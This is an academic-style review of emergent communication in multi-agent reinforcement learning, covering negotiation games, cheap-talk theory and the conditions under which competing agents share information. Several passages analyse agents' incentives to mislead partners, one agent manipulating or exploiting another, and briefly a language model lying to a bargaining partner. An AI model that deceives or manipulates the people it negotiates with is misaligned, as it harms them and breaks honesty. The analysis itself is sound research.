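Lowe and colleagues divide communication into positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening, where the messages an agent receives change its behaviour. They produced agents that signalled even though their messages did not change the listener's behaviour.

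Researchers trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chose an action and a table of payoffs set their rewards. The payoffs changed each round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, the agents exchanged symbols. One agent's symbols came to predict its next action, which looked like an announcement of its plans. But when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the link between the sender's original symbol and its action was about as strong (0.198 compared with 0.202 on their measure). The partner never received the original symbols, so they could not have been helping it.

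Symbols and actions were linked because the parts of the network that chose them shared earlier layers, which had learnt to separate situations that called for different actions. Even an untrained message component therefore tended to produce different symbols for different actions. With separate networks for actions and messages, the measure fell to 0.028.

In Cao and colleagues' agents, too, one hidden state feeds both the message and the request. B needs its own utilities to make sensible requests, so information about them could leak into its messages by accident. The probe results give some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation, because leakage would have to affect B strongly and A hardly at all. A has the same kind of network and also needs its own utilities, yet its messages revealed almost nothing about them.

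The higher reward is better evidence that A was listening. Lowe and colleagues consider such a gain sufficient evidence of communication if separate agents are trained with and without the channel, as Cao and colleagues did. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious, because the extra machinery for a channel might help an agent learn even if it carries no messages. This objection is weaker here because the silent agents also received a symbol each turn, though always the same one.

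Lazaridou and Baroni also note that agents can exchange information through the number of turns they take. Silent agents can do this too, so it can't easily explain why agents with symbols did better.

### Changing the message

The direct way to test whether an agent listens is to change only the message it receives. In the strawberry game, a researcher could keep the pool and A's utilities fixed and replace B's message with one B sent in a game where strawberries were worthless to it. If A understands the symbols, it should go back to asking for the strawberry. If its request stays at [0,5,0], the original concession had some other cause. Cao and colleagues report no such test.

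Cutting the channel after training would be a poorer test. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when it receives an unfamiliar input, even if its usual input contains nothing useful. Using a real message from another game avoids much of this problem.

Lowe and colleagues turned the idea into a measure called the causal influence of communication. For each game, they tried every possible message and measured how much the listener's action probabilities changed. In their payoff games, changing the message had almost no effect in 89 per cent of cases when each agent had two actions, and in 99.9 per cent when each had eight.

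The comparison should be made within each game. A message that B values strawberries at 6 should make A give them up if A values them at 3 and keep them if A values them at 9. Averaged over many games, these two responses could cancel out, making A appear to ignore a message it was using correctly.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, applied a similar test to a cooperative game. One agent saw a fruit and the other saw two tools, and both earned a reward if either chose the better tool for the fruit. Some tools are useful for most fruits, so agents without memory chose correctly 84.8 per cent of the time even without messages. With messages, they chose correctly 96.9 per cent of the time.

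Bouchacourt and Baroni checked whether the messages were responsible by comparing the listener's response to the actual message with its average response to ten randomly drawn alternatives. They counted a game as two-way communication if each agent had noticeably influenced the other at least once. The proportion of such games rose from 1.4 per cent without messages to 88 per cent with them. The agent with the fruit had more influence than the agent with the tools, which usually made the final choice. Similarly, in the negotiation game B supplies information and A decides, but there the influence appears to go almost entirely in one direction.

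Researchers now apply related tests to language models. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) measures whether a model's choices in a game depend on the most frequent symbol in the numerical messages it receives. To estimate how much dependence would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled whole sequences of messages between runs. The models' choices were associated with numbers that other models had produced, but not with random numbers presented in the same way.

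Even a strong causal effect doesn't show how the listener uses a message. Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that measures of causal influence mainly detect whether an agent follows orders, not whether it can weigh or reject a message. In the negotiation game, A might treat B's symbols as an instruction to leave B the strawberry, or as a report that the strawberry is worth 10 to B. A researcher could distinguish the two by keeping B's message fixed and changing A's utilities. If A follows instructions, it would make the same request each time, but if it compares values, it would sometimes keep the strawberry.

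### Why two channels were worse than one

The prosocial agents scored 0.92 when they could see both symbols and offers, compared with 0.99 when they could see only symbols. They could have matched the higher score by ignoring the offers and using the same code.

Cao and colleagues conjecture that the agents became stuck in a local optimum, a way of playing that no small change improves, though a much better one exists. Offers have a fixed meaning from the start, so agents can learn to respond to them before the symbols mean anything. Once the agents rely on offers, neither gains by being the first to use the symbols.

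The scores fit this explanation. Agents with both channels did about as well as agents with only visible offers, which scored 0.93. But silent agents also had a good routine, which scored 0.95, and agents with only symbols developed a code even though they could have used that routine. The conjecture therefore has to explain why visible offers were a greater obstacle to developing a code than the silent routine was.

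Hidden offers may give agents a reason to attend to symbols early in training. An agent has to decide whether to accept an offer it can't see, and many early offers are impossible. Any information about the offer that leaks into the symbols by accident may help it decide. When the offer is visible, the agent can judge it directly and the symbols add little. Lowe and colleagues similarly found that messages in their payoff games were largely redundant, because agents could already predict their partner's action well from the payoffs.

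The disadvantage of having two channels also depended on how the agents were trained. When every game allowed ten turns, prosocial agents scored 0.96 with both channels, 0.96 with offers alone and 0.95 with symbols alone. In ASAPP Research's reimplementation, two channels gave the best result, about 0.96. Training a pair with symbols alone until it reached 0.99, then allowing offers as well and continuing training, could test the conjecture more directly. If the difficulty lies in discovering the code, the pair should keep using the code once offers are allowed.

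## Why do selfish agents leave the word channel unused?

Prosocial agents learned to communicate through the linguistic channel, but selfish agents gained nothing from it. Cao and colleagues found that selfish pairs trained with only the linguistic channel open reached a joint reward share of 0.75, while those trained with both channels closed reached 0.77. Each figure has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the difference is negligible. Both are close to the 0.73 we would expect if one agent took all the items in every game.

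### One symbol, repeated

The selfish agents' messages consisted mostly of one repeated symbol. A string that stays the same from game to game carries no information about the current game. Probes trained on the messages predicted one agent's utilities with 21 per cent accuracy and the other's with 25 per cent, hardly better than chance. Since the messages carried almost no information, there is little point in asking whether the selfish agents listened to each other.

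One possible reason the unused channel didn't fill up with random symbols is that REINFORCE credits every symbol sent in a good game, whether or not it helped. If the partner ignores the symbols, the resulting changes to the agent's policy have no consistent direction, but they can still add up by chance until one symbol dominates, and a symbol the agent rarely sends has few chances to recover. Only the entropy bonus counteracts this. ASAPP Research's reimplementation weighted this bonus at 0.0001 for symbols, compared with 0.005 or 0.01 for requests, so the agents got very little reward for varying their messages.

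Cao and colleagues describe the selfish agents with symbols as alternating, so that sometimes one agent took everything and sometimes the other did. The agents had no memory of past games, so they could not have kept an agreement to take turns. Which agent gave in must have depended on something else, such as the pool, the utilities or the stage of training.

### Conflict of interest and one-shot play

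Cao and colleagues offer two explanations for why selfish agents leave the word channel unused. First, an agent has reason to mislead a partner that competes with it for the same items, so the partner does well to ignore its messages. Second, although the same two networks play millions of games together, neither remembers whether the other's earlier messages were false, so an honest agent builds no reputation. Agents that remember their past games could have more reason to be honest.

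Lazaridou and Baroni see the result as support for earlier game-theoretic work on communication between parties with different interests. But conflict alone doesn't explain why the agents don't use the word channel at all. In theory, parties whose interests only partly conflict can still exchange some information through cheap talk, and two agents with different utilities nearly always have something to gain from a trade.

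Learning doesn't rule out informative talk between such parties either. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied an advisor that learns from its rewards which message to send to a decision maker. The advisor always wants a higher decision than is best for the decision maker, so it has a reason to exaggerate. In simulations, its messaging strategy kept changing, but its messages remained highly informative, and both parties did better than in the best equilibrium of the standard theory.

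In that game, the advisor's information helps the listener decide well. In the negotiation game, if a selfish agent's request is hidden, nothing the agent could learn about its partner would change which request is best for it to make.

### Why a hidden request should be for everything

Cao and colleagues note in a footnote that the selfish agents ask for everything regardless of what their partner says. This follows from the rules of the game with hidden offers.

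1. A request affects an agent's reward only if the partner accepts it. The agent then gets the value of the items it asked for. No utility is below zero, so the whole pool is worth at least as much to it as any part of the pool.
2. The partner decides whether to accept by looking at the pool, its own utilities and the message. It can't see the request. If the agent changes its request and sends the same message, the chance of acceptance stays the same.
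3. If the partner refuses, the request has no further effect. The partner never saw it, and the agent that made it doesn't remember it.
4. Asking for the whole pool is therefore never worse than asking for less, whichever message the agent sends with it. It is strictly better than leaving out anything the agent values, provided that the partner might accept.

In the strawberry game, a prosocial A gave up the strawberry after receiving B's message. The pool held four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, worth 1, 7 and 9 points each to A. A selfish A would get 35 points from the cherries alone, 44 from the cherries and the strawberry, and 48 from the whole pool. If B accepts each of these requests with the same probability q, A earns 35q, 44q or 48q points on average. This comparison doesn't depend on B's utilities, so A would still do best to request the whole pool even if B reported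 them honestly and A understood the report perfectly.

A could still gain by influencing q, for example if B took some symbol to mean "I am asking only for the cherries" and accepted more often on seeing it. But A would then send that symbol in every game and ask for everything anyway. B would earn nothing by responding to the symbol, so training would remove any tendency to do so. The symbols can't usefully describe A's request because it is always the same.

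This leaves the agents in what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. The argument holds even when the agents' interests are only weakly opposed. Suppose A cares almost entirely about cherries and B almost entirely about peppers. They could both do very well by trading, but as long as A places any value on peppers, it should ask for all the peppers too.

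The exception is an item type worth zero to the agent making the request. The agent could honestly report that it doesn't want those items, but this wouldn't raise its reward, so it has no incentive to develop a symbol for them.

### Who gives in

Suppose both agents ask for everything and B always refuses A's requests. A then earns nothing whether it accepts or holds out, so the reward favors neither choice. But B sometimes fails to ask for items that are worthless to it, and if A values even a few of them, it does better by accepting.

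The silent games in the original experiment fit this pattern closely. They lasted an average of 3.00 turns, and B took nearly everything. If that count includes the accepting turn, the simplest explanation is that A made a hidden request, B refused it and made its own request, and A accepted on turn 3.

The roles could also be reversed. If A never accepts, B might as well accept, and the game ends on turn 2 with A holding the pool. Both arrangements are equilibria, and the incentives don't determine which one a pair will reach. Two sets of experiments could therefore both show that selfish agents don't talk but differ in which agent wins.

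### When every game lasts ten turns

One result in the original experiments appears to contradict this. When Cao and colleagues allowed exactly ten turns in every game, selfish agents with symbols reached a joint reward share of 0.74, while silent ones reached 0.23. They don't explain the difference, which is far larger than the gain prosocial agents got from symbols.

The symbols seem to have helped the agents reach deals more often. If a completed deal is worth about 0.75 on average, silent agents, who scored 0.23, must have agreed in roughly three games out of ten, and agents with symbols, who scored 0.74, in nearly all of them. The symbols probably didn't help the agents find better divisions, because 0.74 is still about what a pair earns when one agent takes everything.

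The test procedure may explain part of this. A silent agent's inputs never change during a game, and the tests use only its most probable action, so it either accepts at the first opportunity or never accepts in that game. An agent that accepts with probability 0.4 on each turn will usually make a deal within ten turns in training, where it samples its actions, but will never accept in the tests.

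Symbols can break this deadlock without conveying anything about utilities. If the partner's string changes from one turn to the next, an agent can refuse after one string and accept after another. Researchers could test this by giving the agents strings taken at random from other games. If the score stayed near 0.74, the agents would need only variation in their inputs, not information from their partner.

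The random turn limit may have hidden the problem by making it riskier to hold out for a better offer. If one agent learns to accept immediately, the pair can reach a deal without exchanging symbols.

### Visible offers and symbols together

When both channels are open, B can see that A has asked for everything and can refuse, so the argument about hidden requests doesn't apply. A has to leave B something, and knowing B's utilities would help A choose what to leave. In the strawberry game, A could offer B the four peppers, which are worth only 4 points to A but 28 to B.

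Selfish agents with both channels still coordinated only through their offers, according to Lazaridou and Baroni's summary of the result. Conflict of interest is a more plausible cause here, because if A gives up the items B says it wants, B has reason to overstate its value for everything. But prosocial agents have no such reason, and they too did no better with both channels than with visible offers alone. Something else kept them from using the symbols, perhaps the local optimum that Cao and colleagues suspected, and it could have affected selfish agents as well. The experiment with both channels is therefore poor evidence about the effect of selfishness, and the experiment with symbols alone is better evidence.

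### An attempt to repeat the result

Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the game and trained selfish agents in it. They confirmed that the agents failed to communicate through symbols, but could not reproduce how the agents had divided the rewards, even after consulting the original researchers. In the original experiment, agents with symbols took turns taking everything, so each did about equally well over many games. In the reproduction, agent A dominated.

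The average combined score is the same whether one agent dominates or each takes the pool half of the time, because both agents' utilities come from the same distribution. But a dominant agent has different reasons for staying silent than an agent that wins half of the time.

A dominant agent that takes the whole pool already receives the highest reward the game allows, so information from its partner could not raise it. Agents that alternate each receive only about half of the available reward on average. With visible offers, both received more than half, so both would have gained from a reliable way of arranging trades. If the original finding is correct, the possibility that both could gain was not enough to make them communicate.

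Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute A's dominance to its first move. Moving first could give A an early advantage. If untrained agents accept half of the requests they receive, B accepts A's first request in half of all games, and A accepts B's first request in a quarter. B then accepts A's second request in an eighth of games, and A accepts B's second in a sixteenth. Each of A's requests is therefore accepted in twice as many games as B's next one.

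A is therefore rewarded more often for large requests and may learn to ask for everything before B does, while B gets more practice at accepting. This could tip a pair towards A taking the pool, but it can't explain why B took the pool in the original silent games. Neither arrangement is more stable than the other, so small differences in the training setup may reverse the outcome.

### Letting the agents hide their offers

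Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether the agents would communicate if they did not have to invent a code. Each agent could either reveal its actual proposal to its partner or mask it, so a failure to communicate could not be due to the difficulty of learning a code.

Agent A learned to hide its offers, while agent B learned to reveal its own. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that A fails to communicate because it benefits from staying silent and, more generally, that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it.

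Their other results support the first part of this conclusion, since A did much better when both agents' offers were hidden than when both were visible. The comparison isn't perfect, because it changes what both agents can see, while the masking test lets A hide its offers and still see B's. Even so, A probably wouldn't give up its advantage.

The masking test's implications for symbols are less clear. An agent can hide its proposal but can't misrepresent it, so a partner that accepts a proposal it has seen gets exactly what it expected. Nothing guarantees that a symbol is accurate. The test therefore measures whether an agent will disclose true information, while cheap talk also requires the partner to decide whether to believe the message.

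Economists treat these as different problems. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) describes the classic result for senders that can withhold information but can't lie. The receiver assumes the worst about anything the sender conceals, so the sender reveals everything. For example, a driver with a clean record shows it to the insurer, who would otherwise suspect a bad one.

By the same reasoning, B should assume that a hidden request is for the whole pool. If B then refuses, A would do better to show a request that leaves B something. A can profit from hiding its request only if B accepts hidden requests anyway or if A can wait for a good offer from B. In the silent games, B did accept hidden requests, because it had learnt that refusing earned even less.

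The classic result also fails in some settings where the receiver makes the next offer. In an example from Ali and colleagues, a buyer can prove to a seller how much a good is worth to it, and the seller then names a final price. A buyer that proves its exact value gains nothing, because the seller will charge that amount. The negotiating agents face a similar risk. If A shows a request for cherries, B learns something about what A values and can use it to make a counter-offer that gives A just enough to accept.

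But the risk of giving away private values applies to B's offers as much as to A's, and B revealed its own. The masking result therefore seems to depend more on bargaining position than on that risk. A could do well without showing its offers, while B needed A to see that accepting would be worthwhile.

B's behaviour shows that a selfish agent will communicate when its partner has good reason to trust what it sees. A had no such reason to trust B's symbols, because it could not check them against B's hidden request. So A may leave the word channel unused because it has little to gain from communicating, while B may do so because it has no way to be believed, even though it has an incentive to communicate.

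### A deal that needs both proposals

Noukhovitch and colleagues then changed the game so that a deal requires the two agents' proposals to match, rather than just one agent's acceptance. Each agent therefore has to ask for what the other leaves, and neither gets anything if both ask for everything.

The change removes the second step of the argument about hidden requests. A's chance of a deal now depends directly on what it asks for, even though B still can't see the request. Suppose in the strawberry game B is about to ask for the peppers and the strawberry, [4,0,1].

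| A's request | Points to A under the original rule, if B accepts | Points to A under the matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cherries only, [0,5,0] | 35 | 35 |
| Cherries and strawberry, [0,5,1] | 44 | 0 |
| Everything, [4,5,1] | 48 | 0 |

Under the original rule, A should ask for everything, whatever message it receives. Under the matching rule, it should ask for the cherries, but only if it knows what B will request. A message that reveals B's request is therefore worth 35 points to A. B also benefits if A understands the message, because otherwise B gets nothing. Once B has announced a request, it has good reason to make that request, because a different one would no longer match A's.

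Staying silent now hurts both agents, and the selfish agents began to communicate through the linguistic channel. The gain was unstable, so this result is weaker evidence than the prosocial agents' consistent success with symbols. But it shows that selfish rewards and ordinary learning rules don't by themselves prevent agents from using symbols.

The new rule also leaves more room for symbols to help. A silent pair can make its proposals match every time only by following a convention based on the pool, such as always giving the peppers to A and the cherries to B, because an agent that adjusts the division to its own utilities risks a mismatch. Such a convention yields a joint reward share of about 0.73. Agents that exchanged their utilities honestly and divided the pool accordingly could reach 1, a gain of about 0.27. Under the original rule, silent prosocial agents had only 0.05 left to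 gain.

A similar effect appears in negotiations between language models. In the 2026 paper *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, pairs of models submitted requests that failed if their total exceeded the supply. When the models were competing, talking before making requests raised their joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 per cent.

The agents can make matching proposals without revealing their utilities, however. A could use its symbols only to announce a demand, such as everything except one pepper in the strawberry game. If B believes this, its best reply is to ask for the one pepper, which is worth 7 points to B. A gets 47 points, so together they get 54, a joint reward share of 0.74. The agents have communicated successfully, but their joint share is hardly better than the average when one agent takes everything.

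This suggests one way the gain could become unstable. Once B has learnt to follow A's announcements, A earns more by announcing larger demands. As A's demands grow, B has less to lose by ignoring them, and if A demands the whole pool, B has no reason to make a matching request. The code could then break down and have to form again. Calvano and colleagues observed a related cycle in their advisor, which kept inflating its messages as the listener adjusted to them. To see whether the negotiating agents go through the same cycle, researchers would need to track their demands and symbols throughout training, as well as the final reward.

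## How much conflict of interest can talk survive?

Selfish agents began to use symbols once a deal required their requests to match, even though they still competed for the same items. Agents can therefore communicate despite some conflict of interest, and economists have a standard model for working out how much.

### A sender that wants a little more

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a sender that knows a fact and a receiver that acts on the sender's message. In their best-known example, the fact is a number m, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses an action y and wants it to equal m. The sender wants it to equal m + b, where b is the sender's bias. Their losses are

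receiver: (y − m)², sender: (y − m − b)².

Suppose b is 0.05 and m is 0.40, so the sender would like the receiver to choose 0.45. If the receiver took reports literally, the sender would report 0.45. If the receiver then learned to subtract 0.05 from every report, the sender would report 0.50. The same incentive to misreport rules out any code that reveals m exactly, however small the bias.

Talk can be useful even when the sender is biased because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, a message need not have a precise meaning. If the receiver distinguishes only a few vague messages, the smallest available exaggeration may be bigger than the sender wants, so the sender may prefer to be truthful.

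With a bias of 1/20, the sender can use three messages: "low" for m below 2/15, "middle" for m between 2/15 and 7/15, and "high" for anything above. The receiver's best response is to choose the midpoint of the interval, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A sender with m = 0.40 wants the receiver to choose 0.45. Saying "middle" gets 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, and saying "high" gets 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so the sender truthfully says "middle".

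The cut points have to satisfy one condition. A sender exactly at a cut point must be indifferent between the messages on either side, since otherwise senders just next to it would switch. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in an article also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, turn this condition into a rule for finding each cut point from the two before it:

a(i+1) = 2a(i) − a(i−1) + 4b.

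This means that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest of N intervals has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Because L has to be positive, N messages are possible only if

2N(N−1)b < 1.

For b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15 and the next is 1/5 longer, so the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15.

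| Number of messages | The bias must be below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/24 |
| 5 | 1/40 |
| 10 | 1/180 |

When the bias b is 1/4 or more, the sender can't convey anything. When it is smaller, both sides gain from talking. With a bias of 1/20, three messages reduce the receiver's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.016 and the sender's from 0.086 to 0.018. Two messages, with the range of m divided at 0.4, would leave the receiver with a loss of 0.023. Before the sender learns m, both parties prefer the equilibrium with the most messages.

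### What the result allows

Noukhovitch and colleagues worry that failures like the one Cao and colleagues saw with selfish agents have encouraged the belief that only fully cooperative agents can learn to communicate. Crawford and Sobel's result doesn't support that belief, because although any bias prevents complete honesty, some communication remains possible unless the bias is large.

The result also doesn't guarantee that two parties will communicate as much as they could. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, the full theorem says that if a game allows at most N messages in equilibrium, it also has an equilibrium for each smaller number, down to one message, which is babbling. The three-message code in the example is therefore possible, but the theory doesn't predict that anyone will find it.

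Learning may narrow the set of possible outcomes. Calvano and colleagues also studied their learning advisor in a case without bias, where equilibria range from babbling to complete honesty. They show that the advisor's messages become highly informative but almost never fully so. Babbling doesn't last because the advisor moves away from any policy that a small change could improve.

Interests can also coincide in some situations and diverge in others. Dickhaut and colleagues tried a bias proportional to m, so the two parties agree completely when m is 0 and differ by 0.03 when m is 1. The sender could then use any number of messages, but the extra ones were crowded near 0. Even with 50 messages, the highest one covered every value of m from 0.71 to 1.

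### Reporting values and reporting rankings

A biased sender in Crawford and Sobel's example wants to exaggerate only slightly, but an agent bargaining over items has a stronger incentive to exaggerate. Suppose both agents report what each item is worth to them, each item goes to the agent with the higher report, and a coin flip settles ties. An agent that values a strawberry at 3 gains by reporting 10, because this can only improve its chance of getting the strawberry, and an agent that values it at 9 has the same reason to report 10.

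Every agent therefore reports 10 for anything it values at all. An item that is worthless to one agent goes to the other, and each remaining item goes to the winner of a coin flip. The joint reward share is then about 0.80, the same as if one agent had taken everything except the items worthless to it.

Farrell and Rabin describe a similar problem with a job applicant who wants the better-paid, more demanding job whatever her ability. The employer learns nothing when she says she is able, because she would say so either way. A vaguer claim wouldn't help, because she would be tempted to exaggerate by any amount.

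A comparison between items is harder to exaggerate than a claim about one item, because ranking one item higher means ranking another lower. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) gives conditions under which an expert can credibly rank several issues even when it could not make credible claims about a single one. Their later paper, *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, shows that an expert whose preferences don't depend on the facts can always make credible comparisons.

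Suppose two agents, A and B, have to divide one pepper and one cherry, and A values the pepper at 9 and the cherry at 4. Each agent reports only which item it prefers. If they name different items, each gets the one it named. If they name the same item, a coin toss decides who gets it, and the other agent gets the remaining item.

| B's report | A's expected points if it truthfully names the pepper | A's expected points if it names the cherry |
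|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 9 | 6.5 |
| Pepper | 6.5 | 4 |

In both rows, telling the truth earns A 2.5 points more than lying, which is half the difference between its two values. So A should tell the truth whether or not B is honest, even if it hears B's report first.

Honest rankings also produce better divisions. If the values come from the same distribution as in Cao and colleagues' game, an agent's favourite of two items is worth 6.82 points on average and the other 3.18. Half the time the agents prefer different items and together earn 13.64 points. Otherwise they earn 10. The average is 11.82, compared with a maximum of 13.64, so the joint reward share is about 0.87, halfway between the shares from random and perfect division.

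The other half remains because a ranking doesn't show how strongly an agent wants each item. If A values the items at 10 and 9 and B values them at 2 and 1, the total is highest when A gets both, but the rule gives each agent one. Asking the agents how strong their preferences are, and giving a disputed item to the one with the stronger preference, would bring back the problem with reported values, because both agents would claim the strongest preference possible.

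### Who keeps the rule?

The example depends above all on the agents following the division rule. Under this rule, the reports determine who gets what, so they are no longer cheap talk in the strict sense.

Cao and colleagues' game has no such rule. After hearing that B prefers the cherry, a selfish A would still ask for both items if its request were hidden. If requests were visible and the pool were larger, A could use B's answer to drive a harder bargain, offering B the cherries and demanding almost everything else in return.

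The other assumptions matter less. With several units of each type, the agents would have to say which pile they prefer rather than which single item. For example, in the strawberry game, B valued the strawberry at 10 and each pepper at 7, but the four peppers together were worth 28. The coin need not be fair, because telling the truth never lowers an agent's expected reward, whatever the odds. A biased coin would favour one agent, though. The agents also need a shared way to settle ties.

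In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) ask what talk can do when the parties commit to much less. A buyer and a seller exchange messages, the seller posts prices, and the buyer decides what to buy. The seller must honour her prices but makes no promise about how she will use what the buyer tells her.

When there is only one good, talk provably can't raise either party's expected payoff. In one example, the good is worth $100, $50 or $10 to the buyer, and the seller's own cost is also private. The buyer proposes to say "A" if the value is $100 or $10 and "B" if it is $50. Both parties would gain if the buyer kept to this plan. But a buyer who values the good at $50 gets nothing by saying "B" and expects to gain $24 by saying "A", so the seller has no reason to believe either message.

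Talk can help both parties when the buyer has a preference to state. In another example, a dealer has one car, which cost her $30, and the buyer doesn't know whether it is red or blue. Half of the buyers will pay $40 for their preferred colour and nothing for the other. The rest will pay $48 for their preferred colour and $46 for the other. If the buyer says nothing, the dealer charges $46. If the buyer names a colour first, she charges $40 if the car is that colour and $46 if it isn't. Her expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected gain rises from $0.50 to $2.

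However, the incentive to be honest is weak. If both colours are equally likely, a buyer willing to pay $48 expects to gain $4 whether they name the colour they prefer or the other one. Honesty is an equilibrium because lying earns the buyer no more than telling the truth, but an agent that learns from rewards would have no consistent push towards the truth, unlike the agents choosing between a pepper and a cherry.

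Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, argued that talk can also matter in bargaining more generally. According to Yan (2026), in *Pre-auction strategic communication*, they showed that talking beforehand can enlarge the set of equilibria. Bargainers who talk may then reach outcomes that silent ones could not, though neither this nor a gain for both is guaranteed.

Yan's own model shows how bargaining position limits what people reveal. Bidders send messages to a seller before she decides whether to hold an auction or take another offer. A bidder who admits to a high value makes the auction more likely but also gives the seller a reason to charge more. In the equilibria Yan studies, bidders report only whether their value is above a threshold, and the seller holds the auction only if all of them report that it is. With two bidders, the seller does better if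 she can commit in advance to the same minimum price for both. As in the pepper and cherry example, people can reveal more when a rule limits how others use the information.

### Two targets on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how much conflict learned communication can survive. In their game, the sender sees its own target, a random point on a circle. The receiver's target is b degrees further around, but the receiver can't see either target. The sender sends a single symbol, the receiver guesses an angle, and each agent's loss is the number of degrees between the guess and its own target.

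When b, the angle between the agents' targets, is 0, both agents want the same guess. At b = 180 the targets are on opposite sides of the circle, so moving the guess a degree closer to one moves it a degree further from the other. If the symbol carries no information, each agent loses 90 degrees on average, for a total of 180. The lowest possible total is b, which they reach whenever the guess falls on the shorter arc between their targets.

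They trained agents at seven levels of conflict, from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. Each run lasted 480,000 games. The sender learned by REINFORCE. The receiver's loss changes smoothly with its guess, so it could learn from the exact gradient of that loss. At each level, they tried 100 combinations of training settings, including vocabularies of 64 to 256 symbols, and averaged each result over five random starting points.

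The lowest total loss rose as the conflict of interest increased. At moderate levels of conflict it stayed below 180, so the symbols were carrying useful information. At 120 degrees, communication became erratic and almost disappeared, and at 180 degrees, the agents conveyed nothing after some early instability. Even fully cooperative agents didn't score perfectly, partly because a limited set of symbols can't describe every angle exactly.

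These scores come from the best of the 100 combinations, so they show what agents can achieve under favourable settings, not what a typical pair will do.

Comparing the sender's loss with and without communication suggests why communication fails somewhere above 90 degrees. A receiver that understands the sender perfectly will guess its own target, which leaves the sender with a loss of b. The sender does better than it would by staying silent if b is below 90, but worse if b is 120. Both agents could still gain at 120, because a guess halfway between the targets would leave each with a loss of only 60 degrees. But a receiver that knows where both targets are has no reason to stop halfway. The agents lack a rule for dividing the gain, just as selfish agents do when one has revealed which items it wants.

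Noukhovitch and colleagues say that their results match Crawford and Sobel's theory. The general pattern does match, but the argument behind the three-message example requires each interval to be 4b longer than the one before, which is impossible on a circle because the last interval borders the first. If the receiver answers each symbol with a single best guess, no informative code is stable at any level of conflict between 0 and 180 degrees. The agents still communicated, but their codes generally never stopped changing.

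### Communication and manipulation

Total loss can be low even when the result is very unequal. If the sender used a fixed, exact code, the receiver could learn to hit its own target every time. The receiver would lose nothing and the sender would lose b, the lowest possible total. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore distinguish communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, which benefits one at the other's expense. They take the distinction from research on animal signals.

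In a comparison experiment, the sender transmitted a number on a continuous scale instead of choosing a symbol. It learned an average and a variance for each target and drew its message from the resulting bell curve. These agents communicated better than the agents with symbols, as measured by total loss.

When the targets were 120 or 150 degrees apart, the best-scoring receivers came close to their own targets, while the sender's loss was usually close to the full 120 or 150 degrees. The sender would have lost only 90 degrees if its messages had meant nothing, so it was giving away information that the receiver used against it. This is the reverse of a language model lying to a bargaining partner, where the speaker exploits the listener.

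Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest choosing training settings by the sum of squared losses, which favours more equal results. With targets 60 degrees apart, a guess in the middle scores 30² + 30² = 1,800, while a guess at the receiver's target scores 60² = 3,600, though both have the same total loss. But this measure doesn't always detect manipulation. At 120 degrees, full exploitation scores 120² = 14,400, which is still better than the 16,200 for not communicating. Noukhovitch and colleagues recognise that researchers must also check that each agent does better than it would without communication.

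Continuous messages don't always lead to manipulation. When the sender learned the logarithm of the variance rather than the variance, the receiver ended up exploiting the sender in far fewer runs. The agents shared the losses fairly evenly even at 120 degrees and performed much better at both 120 and 150. Noukhovitch and colleagues think the original senders did badly partly because the variance was hard to learn. The breakdown at 120 degrees with discrete symbols may therefore also depend on the training setup, so it may not be a fixed limit on communication between competing agents.

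In a negotiation, the equivalent check is to compare what each agent earns with and without the message channel. The selfish agents that had to make matching requests passed this check, because both earned more with symbols than without. A higher joint reward share alone would not have shown that both gained.

One of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples would fail the test even though nobody lies. A seller with two goods asks the buyer which one he values more and sets her prices after hearing the answer. Her expected profit rises from $335 to $339, while the buyer's expected gain falls from $15 to $11. Asking the question moves $4 from the buyer to the seller without creating any value.

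The buyer would be better off if he could refuse to answer. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser argue that he can't, because the seller can say she will treat silence as a preference for the first good. Farrell and Rabin are sceptical of equilibria that work this way. In their example, a job applicant knows which of two tasks is worth doing and would earn more by keeping that to herself. She reveals it in equilibrium only because the employer takes every refusal as a claim about one of the tasks. They find this implausible between people who share a language, since "I won't tell you" has an obvious meaning.

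Agents that invent their own code have no ready-made phrase for refusal. A sender can repeat one symbol in every game, as Cao and colleagues' selfish agents did, but the symbol will count as a refusal only if the receiver has learned to treat it as one.

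## Does learning settle into an equilibrium?

On the circle, the codes that Noukhovitch and colleagues' agents used generally kept changing, even while the agents had low losses. A steady score therefore doesn't show that the agents' strategies are steady, or that they have reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. Even a Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome for both agents.

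A learner's average score can stay flat even though its strategy never settles into an equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) simulates a simple rock-paper-scissors learner that plays against its own current strategy and shifts towards moves that earn more than average. It starts with 40 per cent rock, 35 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors. Its average score is always zero because it wins as often as it loses against itself, but its strategy keeps circling the equilibrium, an even mix of the three moves, without reaching it. An opponent that always played paper against the starting mix would earn 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 points per round, a weakness that the learner's own score doesn't reveal.

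### A moving target

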